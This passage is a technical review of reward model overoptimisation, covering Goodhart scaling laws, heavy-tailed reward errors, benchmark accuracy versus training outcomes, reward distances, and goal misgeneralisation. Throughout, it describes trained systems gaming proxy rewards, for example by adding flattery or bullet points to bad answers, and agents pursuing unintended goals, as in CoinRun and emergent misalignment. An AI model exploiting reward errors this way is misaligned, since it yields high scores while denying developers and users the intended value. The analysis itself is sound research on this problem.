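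The constant α mainly sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as optimisation moves answers away from those the proxy was trained on.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found both formulas by trying different forms. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test. It was chosen using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10.

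Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so

d\* = α / 2β, with a peak gold score of α² / 4β

For reinforcement learning, α − β − β log d = 0, so

d\* = e^(α/β − 1), with a peak gold score of β × d\*

If x is the distance as a multiple of d\*, the gold score as a share of its peak is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning. The constants drop out:

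| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of peak gold score, best-of-n | Share of peak gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | 9 | −300% | −30% |

A small overshoot therefore costs little, but best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice the peak distance.

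The peak's position is very sensitive to β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, reinforcement learning peaks at a KL divergence of 20 with a gold score of 1.8. If β falls to 0.3, it peaks at a KL divergence of 106 with a gold score of 3.1. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had a smaller β, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

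*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that, in its experiments, adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. The penalty acted like early stopping, though the paper notes that this result may depend on its training settings. KL divergence is also not a fair way to compare optimization methods, since reinforcement learning led to a much larger divergence than best-of-n did.

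Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new proxy for each, the formula predicts an extra gold score of βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single run to d = 12.2 would yield no gain, while four runs of about 3 each would yield a gain of 6.8. This assumes that the constants stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

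### Newer models and larger datasets

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that fit a language model directly to comparisons. It replaces the gold score with GPT-4's judgments of the trained models' answers. The formula's typical error on these results is half that of a quadratic curve, which suggests that overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model.

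In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n part of the earlier experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and let each proxy choose from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score it reached at any n.

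This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. The plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (99.0%), so the strong diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The same pattern held when the gold model gave noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

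Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain in true value, for normally distributed true values with a standard deviation of σ:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, the part of the limit set by the data is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Multiplying the data by 500 raises that part by 37%. This supports Grace's expectation that the error shrinks as data grows, but the improvement is slow.

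Their experiment used no human labels and trained no language model against the proxies. They calculated the effect of ideal training with a KL penalty by reweighting the sampled answers, but this can't reveal answers that a trained system would find and the starting model would almost never produce.

### Why the curves aren't yet retained-value curves

The percentages in the table above show true value falling under optimisation, but they don't measure retained value, which the fragility arguments depend on. They compare the gold score with the best result the same proxy achieved, whereas retained value compares it with the best achievable result. Calculating retained value therefore requires knowing how well a system would do if developers optimised it for the gold score directly.

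Suppose direct optimisation would gain c × d at distance d. The limit from Aouad and colleagues grows in this way as long as there is enough data, with c = √2 × σ. For best-of-n, the share of the achievable gain that the proxy delivers is then

(α − βd) / c

This share falls from the start and has halved by the time the gold score peaks. A developer could therefore see true value rise throughout training while the system captures less and less of what was possible.

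A fragility model also needs a scale on which 0 means worthless, but a gold score of 0 means only that the system is no better than the starting model, which may already be quite useful.

The gold standard is itself a reward model, so the curves don't measure any difference between its labels and what people intend. If the gold model scores flattery too highly, a more flattering system counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also note that reward models may make correlated mistakes, in which case a proxy would match the gold model better than it matches what people intend.

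The optimisation was also mild compared with the kind considered in the fragility arguments. Reaching a KL divergence of 100 with best-of-n would take about 10⁴⁴ answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning can go further, but Gao and colleagues say their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their formulas may break down for systems that are. Both formulas imply an unlimited loss as d grows, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

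### When huge overestimates are too common

If the error is normally distributed, very large overestimates are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. It shows that a KL penalty may then fail to stop the system from exploiting the reward model's errors.

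To see why, imagine a system that behaves as before except that it gives an answer with a score of t or more with probability 10/t. This adds about 10 or more to its average score, whatever t is. The KL divergence it uses up depends on how rare such answers were at the start:

| Score t | How often the system now reaches it | KL divergence if the initial chance was 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL divergence if the initial chance was e^(−t) (light tail) |
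|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, a gain of 10 always requires a KL divergence of about 10. With the heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero, whether the gain is 10, 1,000 or any other amount. Kwa and colleagues prove this for every heavy-tailed distribution of scores. They also prove that a light-tailed quantity can barely change on average when the KL divergence is tiny. So if true value is light-tailed and errors make the score heavy-tailed, a system can score ever higher without any gain in true value. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, using "catastrophic" to mean that training achieves nothing rather than that it causes a disaster.

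These results hold regardless of how the error relates to true value, but the reassuring result for light tails assumes that the two are independent. If they are, and both are light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the true value of the optimal system grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens towards zero. Independence means that knowing an answer's quality doesn't help predict how much the reward model overrates it. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice. For example, invented statistics can make an answer worse while raising its score.

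The falling gold scores from 2022 show that at least one of the reassuring conditions can fail, but not which one. If error and true value are independent, favouring higher scores can't lower the average true value from its starting level, even if the error has a heavy tail. So if a system ends up worse than the starting model, that suggests the errors are concentrated on bad answers.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were roughly normally distributed, though its scores for random token strings were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores usually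 imply light-tailed errors, but this evidence covers only two fairly old models.

Restricting scores to a fixed range prevents this particular failure, but it doesn't make the highest-scoring answers good. The theorem proves only that bad high-scoring systems exist. Whether training would find one depends on how the training is done.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Held-out accuracy would be more useful for estimating these losses if it predicted the results of optimisation. The evidence that it does is fairly good for best-of-n and much weaker for reinforcement learning.

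Malik and colleagues took questions from seven existing tests and had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers per question, written by a version of Tulu 3. Answers to most of these tests can be checked directly, which avoids relying on a gold model. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on the tests was 0.87. The selection was weak, with a KL divergence of only 1.8, and the reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

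Seventeen reward models were each used to train the same language model with reinforcement learning. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a comparable model that Tulu's developers had fitted directly to the comparisons averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all brought the language model's average to about 60.3.

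Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so their figures correspond roughly to the peak of the overoptimisation curve. The decline after the peak could still differ greatly between two reward models with equal peaks.

Some high-scoring reward models did much worse. They were built on Meta's instruction-tuned version of a Llama base model, while the trained system was built on Tulu's version of the same base model. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in the reinforcement learning. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap. In a separate test, reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its close relatives slightly higher than other reward models did. A reward model's origin therefore affects its scores, but it isn't clear that this effect caused the poor training results.

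Matching the benchmark to the intended use may help. Ma and colleagues ranked reward models by their accuracy on personal preferences, and again by the quality of the answers they produced through best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They report that the two rankings agree significantly more closely for their benchmark than for earlier ones. But they judged the answers by the same personal criteria that determined the benchmark's labels. Their result is therefore good evidence that a test should resemble the task, but weaker evidence that accuracy on personal preferences would predict success at other tasks.

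### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same smaller language model, the reward model's scores rose steadily in both runs. The system trained with Qwen3-14B improved on independent tests, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

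The models differed in the reasons they gave for their verdicts. In one illustration, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a reward model correctly chooses the more sympathetic answer but justifies the choice by the answer's bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A reward model that relies on bullet points can do well on a benchmark where good answers tend to have them, but a system trained against it can earn the same reward by adding bullet points to a bad answer.

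Lai and colleagues therefore counted a verdict as correct only if the reason was sound too. They measured how well this stricter score and ordinary accuracy correlated with the average results of training:

| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with sound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.220 | 0.963 |

These correlations come from only a handful of reward models with similar accuracies, between about 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3. The low figures for ordinary accuracy also seem to depend heavily on one model, RRM-32B, which failed dramatically. Lai and colleagues publish detailed training results for six other reward models. The correlation calculated from those results is 0.81 for ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.90 for the stricter score. On the other two benchmarks, ordinary accuracy reaches about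 0.65. Checking the reasons still helps, but the advantage is much smaller when RRM-32B is excluded.

That failure still matters most for safety, and ordinary accuracy did not reveal it. Training for accuracy alone can make the problem worse. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%.

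The stricter score depends on an AI judge, Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the reasons matched them. A written reason may not be what produced the verdict, but a mismatch still seems to be a useful warning sign.

### How a more accurate reward model can teach worse

An accurate reward model can also fail because its scores differ too little to guide training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how widely the scores vary among the answers that a language model currently gives to a prompt. A reward model could rank every answer correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the likely ones. Reinforcement learning would then barely favour one likely answer over another.

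The training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least in proportion to 1/variance^(1/3), where the variance is that of the reward model's scores. If all the score gaps shrink to a tenth of their size, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and the minimum time grows about 4.6-fold. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

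In their main experiment, an existing reward model supplied the true values. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of answers. Some mixtures contained more answers from the language model they were about to train, and others more from an existing dataset. They built a sixth reward model by taking the true values and compressing the gaps without changing the order. All the reward models were put on a common scale:

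| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the language model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training against the perfectly accurate model with compressed gaps raised true value much more slowly than training against less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation between variance and the gain in true value across the six reward models was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the language model's own answers and −0.51 when it was measured on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

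The negative correlations don't mean that mistakes help. One of the six models combined perfect accuracy with an artificially low variance, which pulls the correlation down. Also, in longer runs with imperfect proxies, true value levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, and more accurate reward models usually reached a given true value at a smaller KL divergence. A less accurate reward model can therefore give better results at first and worse results later.

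Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models and found that the best reward model depended on the language model. Scores rose most under the reward model with the highest variance, but that model was inaccurate, so true value didn't rise to match.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how the experiments used the scores and when they measured the result:

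| Source | Optimisation | Reward models compared | Link between accuracy and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best of 16 | 113, of widely varying quality | Strong (0.87) |
| Malik and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, best checkpoint | 17 | Separates very weak models from decent ones |
| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | A handful, with similar accuracy | Weak (0.22 to 0.38), partly because of one failure |
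| Razin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, early in training | 6, one with artificially compressed gaps | Negative (−0.28 to −0.51) |

Accuracy measures everything about the scores that matters for best-of-n, which picks from answers the starting model could easily have given. Reinforcement learning moves the model towards new answers, so accuracy on the old ones becomes less relevant. The result depends mostly on the speed of improvement early in training, and on the reward model's worst overestimates later.

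The strength of the optimisation can even reverse which of two reward models is better. Let model A have the normally distributed errors described at the start of this section, with an accuracy of 75%. Model B ranks answers perfectly, except that it places one answer in 1,000 above all the others regardless of its quality, so its accuracy is 99.9%. The average true value of the selected answer, in standard deviations, is:

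| Answers to choose from | Model A (75% accurate) | Model B (99.9% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Model B is better up to about 350 answers and worse beyond that. On a benchmark of 2,000 pairs, model B would make about two mistakes, while model A would make about 500.

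## Putting the measured figures into the fragility models

InstructGPT's reward model is estimated to give the worse answer the higher score in 17% of pairs, assuming that labelers make mistakes independently of one another. Even if that estimate is right, no fragility model takes a share of misranked pairs as its input. Converting the 17% into an input these models accept requires extra assumptions, which often affect the result more than the 17% does.

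### More answers than anyone can test

In the finite model of Cross and colleagues, the error input β is the share of states on which the proxy and human value differ. If every possible ten-token answer to a prompt is a state, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000¹⁰ states, or about 10⁴⁷. If people regard none of these answers as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that tolerates a β of 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. Here that threshold is about 10⁻⁴⁷. Errors of 17% and one in a billion are both far above it, so the model allows a catastrophic proxy in either case. It therefore can't be used to determine whether reducing the error from 17% to 0.1% makes anyone safer.

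Leaving out nonsensical ten-token strings makes little difference, because even if only one string in 10²⁰ made sense, 10²⁷ answers would remain. Perfect answers would raise the threshold, but it would exceed 17% only if people regarded about 17% of all states as perfect. The continuous version has no threshold to compare with 17%, because a catastrophic proxy can pass at any level of error.

Testing can't establish a rate as low as 10⁻⁴⁷. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in N random tests is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so N tests without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/N. Three million tests without an error would rule out rates above about one in a million. A billion tests per second since the Big Bang would give a limit of about 10⁻²⁶, still far too high. If only one answer were bad, a tester would have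 to inspect 95% of all the answers to be 95% sure of finding it.

The share of misranked pairs also differs from the share of misvalued states. A proxy that halves every value is wrong about every state with a nonzero value, yet it ranks all pairs correctly. In the railway example, the agent is wrong about one state in four, but this reverses three of the six pairs. A proxy can misrank a pair only if it is wrong about at least one of the two states, so a proxy that is wrong about a share β of states misranks at most 1 − (1 − β)² of randomly drawn pairs. A 17% error rate on pairs implies that β is at least 8.9%, but β could be as high as 100%. Even the lower bound assumes that test pairs are drawn uniformly from all states, whereas real test pairs contain answers that people or language models tend to write.

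One-token answers are few enough to check completely. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 for some models and 256,000 for others) as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. Nine of the ten models were in the top 20 on RewardBench, but the models ranked the tokens very differently, even when they came from the same developer. Good benchmark results therefore don't determine which answer a reward model scores highest.

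There are at least 16 billion possible two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues searched for extreme scores with an optimisation method, which can find errors but can't show that none remain. Even a complete list of scores would describe only the proxy, so calculating β would also require people's considered value for every token.

The same limit affects safety tests with far less demanding thresholds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that when a harm is rarer than a boundary set by the number of trials testers can run, finding zero failures is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. A stricter definition of harm, under which more events count, can make a category testable again. Otherwise, the paper recommends other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. The theorem covers roughly independent trials,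 and how well testers could do by adapting their search to earlier results remains an open question.

Testers can still estimate the chance of meeting a new kind of failure. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimator, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 10,000 tests reveal 12 kinds of failure that each occur once, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 0.12%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound on this probability that remains valid when developers check it repeatedly and use it to decide when to stop testing. But such an estimate applies only to the conditions of the tests, which optimisation changes. It also doesn't measure severity, and one new kind of failure may matter more than all the known ones.

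### Different losses from the same error rate

The 2ε bound depends on the largest error on any option, which could take almost any value given a 17% misranking rate. Suppose true values run from 0 to 1. If the two answers in every misranked pair differ in true value by less than 0.02, errors of at most 0.01 per answer could explain all the mistakes, and perfect optimisation of the proxy would then lose at most 0.02. If the proxy instead gives even one worthless answer a score of 1, optimising it could lose all the available value. Knowing the average size of the errors wouldn't show which case applies.

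A reward model's accuracy can't be used as a factor in Moorhouse and MacAskill's product model, because accuracy is not the share of a factor that survives. In that model, ten factors kept at 0.95 leave 60% of the value, and ten kept at 0.83 leave 16%. Reading 83% accuracy as the second case would also mean reading 50% accuracy, which a reward model gets by scoring answers at random, as ten factors at 0.5. Those would leave 0.1% of the value, but choosing answers by random scores gives the user an average answer, which may be quite good.

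The 17% figure also doesn't identify which factors the mistakes affect. Suppose the test pairs are split equally among ten factors. A reward model that errs on 17% of the pairs for each factor has an overall error of 17%, but so does one that performs at chance on three factors and errs on 3% of the pairs for the other seven. The second reward model effectively omits three things people care about, which could do far more harm in both this fragility model and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's.

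The figure is more useful if the reward model has the right attributes but the wrong weights. Treat each set of weights as a direction, and suppose the differences between test answers point equally often in every direction. The share of misranked pairs is then the angle between the human and proxy weights divided by 180 degrees. An error of 17% means an angle of about 31 degrees. The retained value still depends on which combinations of the attributes are possible:

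| Possible amounts of two goods, a and b | Retained value with a 17% error |
|---|---|
| Squares add up to at most 1 | 86% |
| Amounts add up to at most 1, and people and proxy favour the same good | 100% |
| Amounts add up to at most 1, worst case | 26% |

In the worst case, people value a about 3.9 times as much as b, but the proxy gives b a very slightly higher weight than a. The system then produces only b, so people get 1 unit of value instead of about 3.9.

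This conversion assumes that the test varies every attribute enough to reveal a wrong weight. If test answers differ in length and style but almost never in honesty, the measured angle gives little information about the weight on honesty. The conversion also assumes that value is a weighted sum of attributes, so the model would need a separate attribute for answers that look honest but aren't.

### What the figure allows under limited optimisation

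Best-of-n selection permits a direct calculation if true values and errors are normally distributed and independent of each other. The correlation between score and true value is then

ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − ½))

For an accuracy of 83%, ρ is 0.86. Using the reward model to pick the best of n answers then achieves 86% of the improvement over an average answer that a perfect reward model would achieve, whatever n is. If the average answer is worth 0.5 and a perfect reward model would pick one worth 0.9, the imperfect model picks one worth about 0.84, which is 94% of 0.9.

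This result assumes the errors don't cluster among the highest scores, and that is the main point in dispute.

The coverage bound of Tang and colleagues allows errors to fall anywhere, but it requires the root-mean-square error. Under the normal assumptions above, an accuracy of 83% corresponds to an error of 0.59 standard deviations of true value. Suppose researchers confirmed the size of the error by some other method but couldn't tell where the errors were. The average true value of the selected answers is at least their average score minus the largest possible average error. If the scores are normally distributed, this gives:

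| Answers to choose from | Largest possible average error | Lowest possible average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1.22 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 1.70 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 2.38 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 3.36 | −0.64 |

An average answer has a value of 0, so the bound guarantees that selection gives an improvement with up to about 32 answers. With 64, selection could make answers worse under the bound.

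Reinforcement learning can make the guarantee uninformative much faster. On the same scale, the ideal solution to the RLHF objective with τ = 1 has a guaranteed gain of about 0.19. At τ = 0.1, the bound multiplies the original error by about 10²⁹, so it can't rule out a large loss, though the true loss could still be small.

### The missing unit

Even a perfect fit to people's comparisons wouldn't provide the scale that the fragility models need. The predicted choices depend only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score for one prompt changes no prediction. The comparisons therefore leave an unknown constant in the scores for each prompt.

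Retained value depends on such constants. Suppose the best possible answer scores 3 and the chosen answer scores 2. The retained value is 67% if a worthless answer would score 0, but 99% if it would score −97. The constants also matter to an agent that can influence which situations it faces, because it has to compare outcomes across situations, not just within one.

The size of the gaps is uncertain too. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied what remains unknown about a reward function after unlimited data, a problem called partial identifiability. They considered people who compare sequences of actions and choose by a formula like Bradley–Terry's:

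P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (value of A − value of B))

Here β is the labeler's consistency, which is separate from the disagreement rate above. If labelers choose A 73% of the time, the gap in value could be 1 with β = 1, or 0.1 with β = 10, because the choices determine only the product of the two. A developer who assumes the wrong consistency gets every gap wrong by the same factor, and this doesn't lower the reward model's accuracy.

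If β is known, noisy choices show how close the options are in value, whereas perfect choices show only their order. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

Learning from behaviour also leaves the values of individual outcomes ambiguous. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and its average value is 5. The outcomes might be worth 5 each, or the first might be worth 10 and the second nothing. Behaviour is the same in both cases until the odds change. If the action always leads to the second outcome in a new environment, its value could be 5 or 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that such changes can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the odds differ. Comparing the two outcomes directly would distinguish these cases, but it can't determine the value of outcomes that were impossible during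 training.

One remedy is to ask people how much a better response is worth to them instead of which response they prefer. Whitfill (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proves that no algorithm using only the order of people's preferences can reliably identify the AI model they like best. For example, one model might correct a serious factual error on one prompt, while another improves the style on a second prompt. Each model wins one comparison, so the order gives no reason to prefer either. But if the correction is worth $5 to the user and the better style $0.50, the first model is more useful.

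Whitfill collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better answers. Training that included these judgments produced better results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard than training on choices alone. Dollars give errors on different prompts a common unit, so an average loss per prompt can be calculated. But wealth affects what people will pay, and someone misled by a flattering answer may pay more for it. The amount someone would pay for a better answer also doesn't indicate how far the worse answer is from worthless.

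### Measuring the distance between reward functions

If someone knew the true reward function, comparing it directly with the learned one would be better than counting misranked pairs. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes EPIC, a distance for this purpose. It illustrates the need for one with an agent whose user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward ranks A first but C above B. The agent goes to A, so its behaviour looks perfect, but if A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the worst option.

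EPIC takes two steps. It removes differences that don't affect which behaviour is best, then computes the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a chosen set of situations. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. When a system gives a single answer to each prompt, the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward for each prompt, which removes the unknown constants. The correlation also does not depend on the scale of the scores.

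EPIC gives an upper limit on regret, the true value lost by following the learned reward. For single answers, the limit is 16 × K × D times the overall size of the true reward, where D is the EPIC distance. K is the largest factor by which the best behaviour under either the true or the learned reward makes any situation more common than in the chosen set. Under the normal assumptions used above, an error of 17% corresponds to an EPIC distance of 0.26. If the true reward has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the regret limit is then 4.2K. Even with K at its minimum of 1, this is more than the gain from picking the best of 10,000 answers with a perfect reward model. If the chosen set covers 10⁴⁷ answers evenly and the system always gives the same one, K is 10⁴⁷.

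Removing the irrelevant differences can introduce errors. EPIC combines situations at random, which produces some transitions that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward's values are inaccurate on these transitions because they fall outside its training distribution. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD, which uses information about which transitions can occur.

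Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, give a stronger guarantee with a family of distances. A STARC distance first removes differences that never change which of two policies is better (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). It then rescales both rewards to a standard size and measures how far apart they are. If the learned reward ranks a second policy at least as high as a first, switching from the first to the second satisfies

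true value lost ≤ U × d × (value of best policy − value of worst policy)

where d is the distance and U is a constant for the environment. This is close to what a fragility model needs. It expresses the loss as a share of what is at stake, and it holds however strongly a system optimises. There is also a matching lower limit, so a large distance guarantees that some switch the learned reward approves of would lose a lot. EPIC lacks this property because its limit depends on the size of the rewards, not on how much policies differ. A guaranteed loss of at most 0.1 is no help if the best and worst policies differ by only 0.05.

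Skalse and colleagues tested these distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. In a simulation of a robot arm, however, the estimated STARC distance between two equivalent reward functions was about 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimate for a reward and its exact opposite was 1.71. Sampling noise apparently only adds to the estimate. The estimates still put the reward functions in the expected order, but a developer couldn't tell from a distance of 0.90 whether a learned reward was perfect or seriously wrong.

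Measuring specification error with either distance requires the true reward. For a language model, that means the endorsed value of every answer in the comparison, which is what the reward model was supposed to supply. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest measuring the distance to a carefully built substitute and adding the substitute's distance from the truth. If a learned reward is 0.1 from the substitute and the substitute is at most 0.05 from the truth, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the truth. But measuring the 0.05 also requires the true reward.

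They also suggest comparing many reward models and putting more trust in large groups that agree. This would help if the models' faults were independent. But reward models trained on similar labels may all reward flattery, and would then form a large group because they share that fault.

### When the trained system pursues something else

Even if the specification error were zero, with the reward right in every situation, a system trained on it could still acquire a different aim. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the system remains competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the term comes from two groups of researchers who demonstrated the behaviour in 2022.

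The best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game. The agent's task was to collect a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end. During training, an agent that pursued the coin and one that headed for the end would have earned the same reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates this problem from goal misspecification, where the goal given to the system is an imperfect proxy. No reward model was at fault in CoinRun, because the designers wanted the agent to collect the coin.

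*Institutional AI* (2026) describes two similar cases. In one, agents used keys to open chests in an environment with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the proportions were reversed, they collected all the keys, although half of them were useless. In the other, the language model Gopher learned to ask for missing values before evaluating an expression. It asked a redundant question even when no values were missing. These mistakes are fairly harmless, but a better reward score in training wouldn't have revealed them.

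Perfect labels don't remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained to predict labels that are always correct. It might learn to give the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both strategies are optimal in training, but they give different labels when the engineer would be wrong, which is when people most need the correct answer.

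How much value is lost to this gap depends on how often the two goals conflict in use. If the coin is at the end in 99% of new levels and off the agent's path in the rest, an agent that ignores the coin fails in 1% of them. If the coin is at the end in only half the levels, the agent fails in the other half. The reward is equally accurate in both cases, so adding its measured error to the calculation doesn't change either failure rate.

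*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on which goals such agents learn. Brown and Young rewarded small neural networks for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, training some agents on one goal and others on two in succession. They then put 108 agents in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, for 276 pairs of objects.

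Training had not taught the agents how to choose between most of these objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object with the same kind of formula that reward models use, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice on 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first goal often persisted after training on the second, and reversing the order of the two goals could change an agent's final preferences significantly.

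Two systems trained on the same final reward may therefore have different goals because of what they learned earlier. Language models also go through several stages of training, but these agents were tiny and their goals were coloured shapes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them. The results are partly encouraging, because Brown and Young's simple model of how preferences develop during training predicted the agents' choices well, even for kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to.

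The closest recent evidence from language models is emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises studies in which additional training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, made a language model behave badly across many subjects. Unlike in CoinRun, the training data itself was often bad. These studies suggest that a few errors concentrated in one subject could do more damage than their share of the test pairs implies. If a reward model consistently favours harmful medical advice, the system trained with it might learn to behave badly on other subjects too.

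Training can reduce the ambiguity by including situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that it helps to choose training situations where the agent currently loses the most value. In CoinRun, this would favour levels with the coin away from the end, because an agent that ignores the coin loses the most there. For a language model, finding the equivalent situations would require knowing how much true value its current answers lose.
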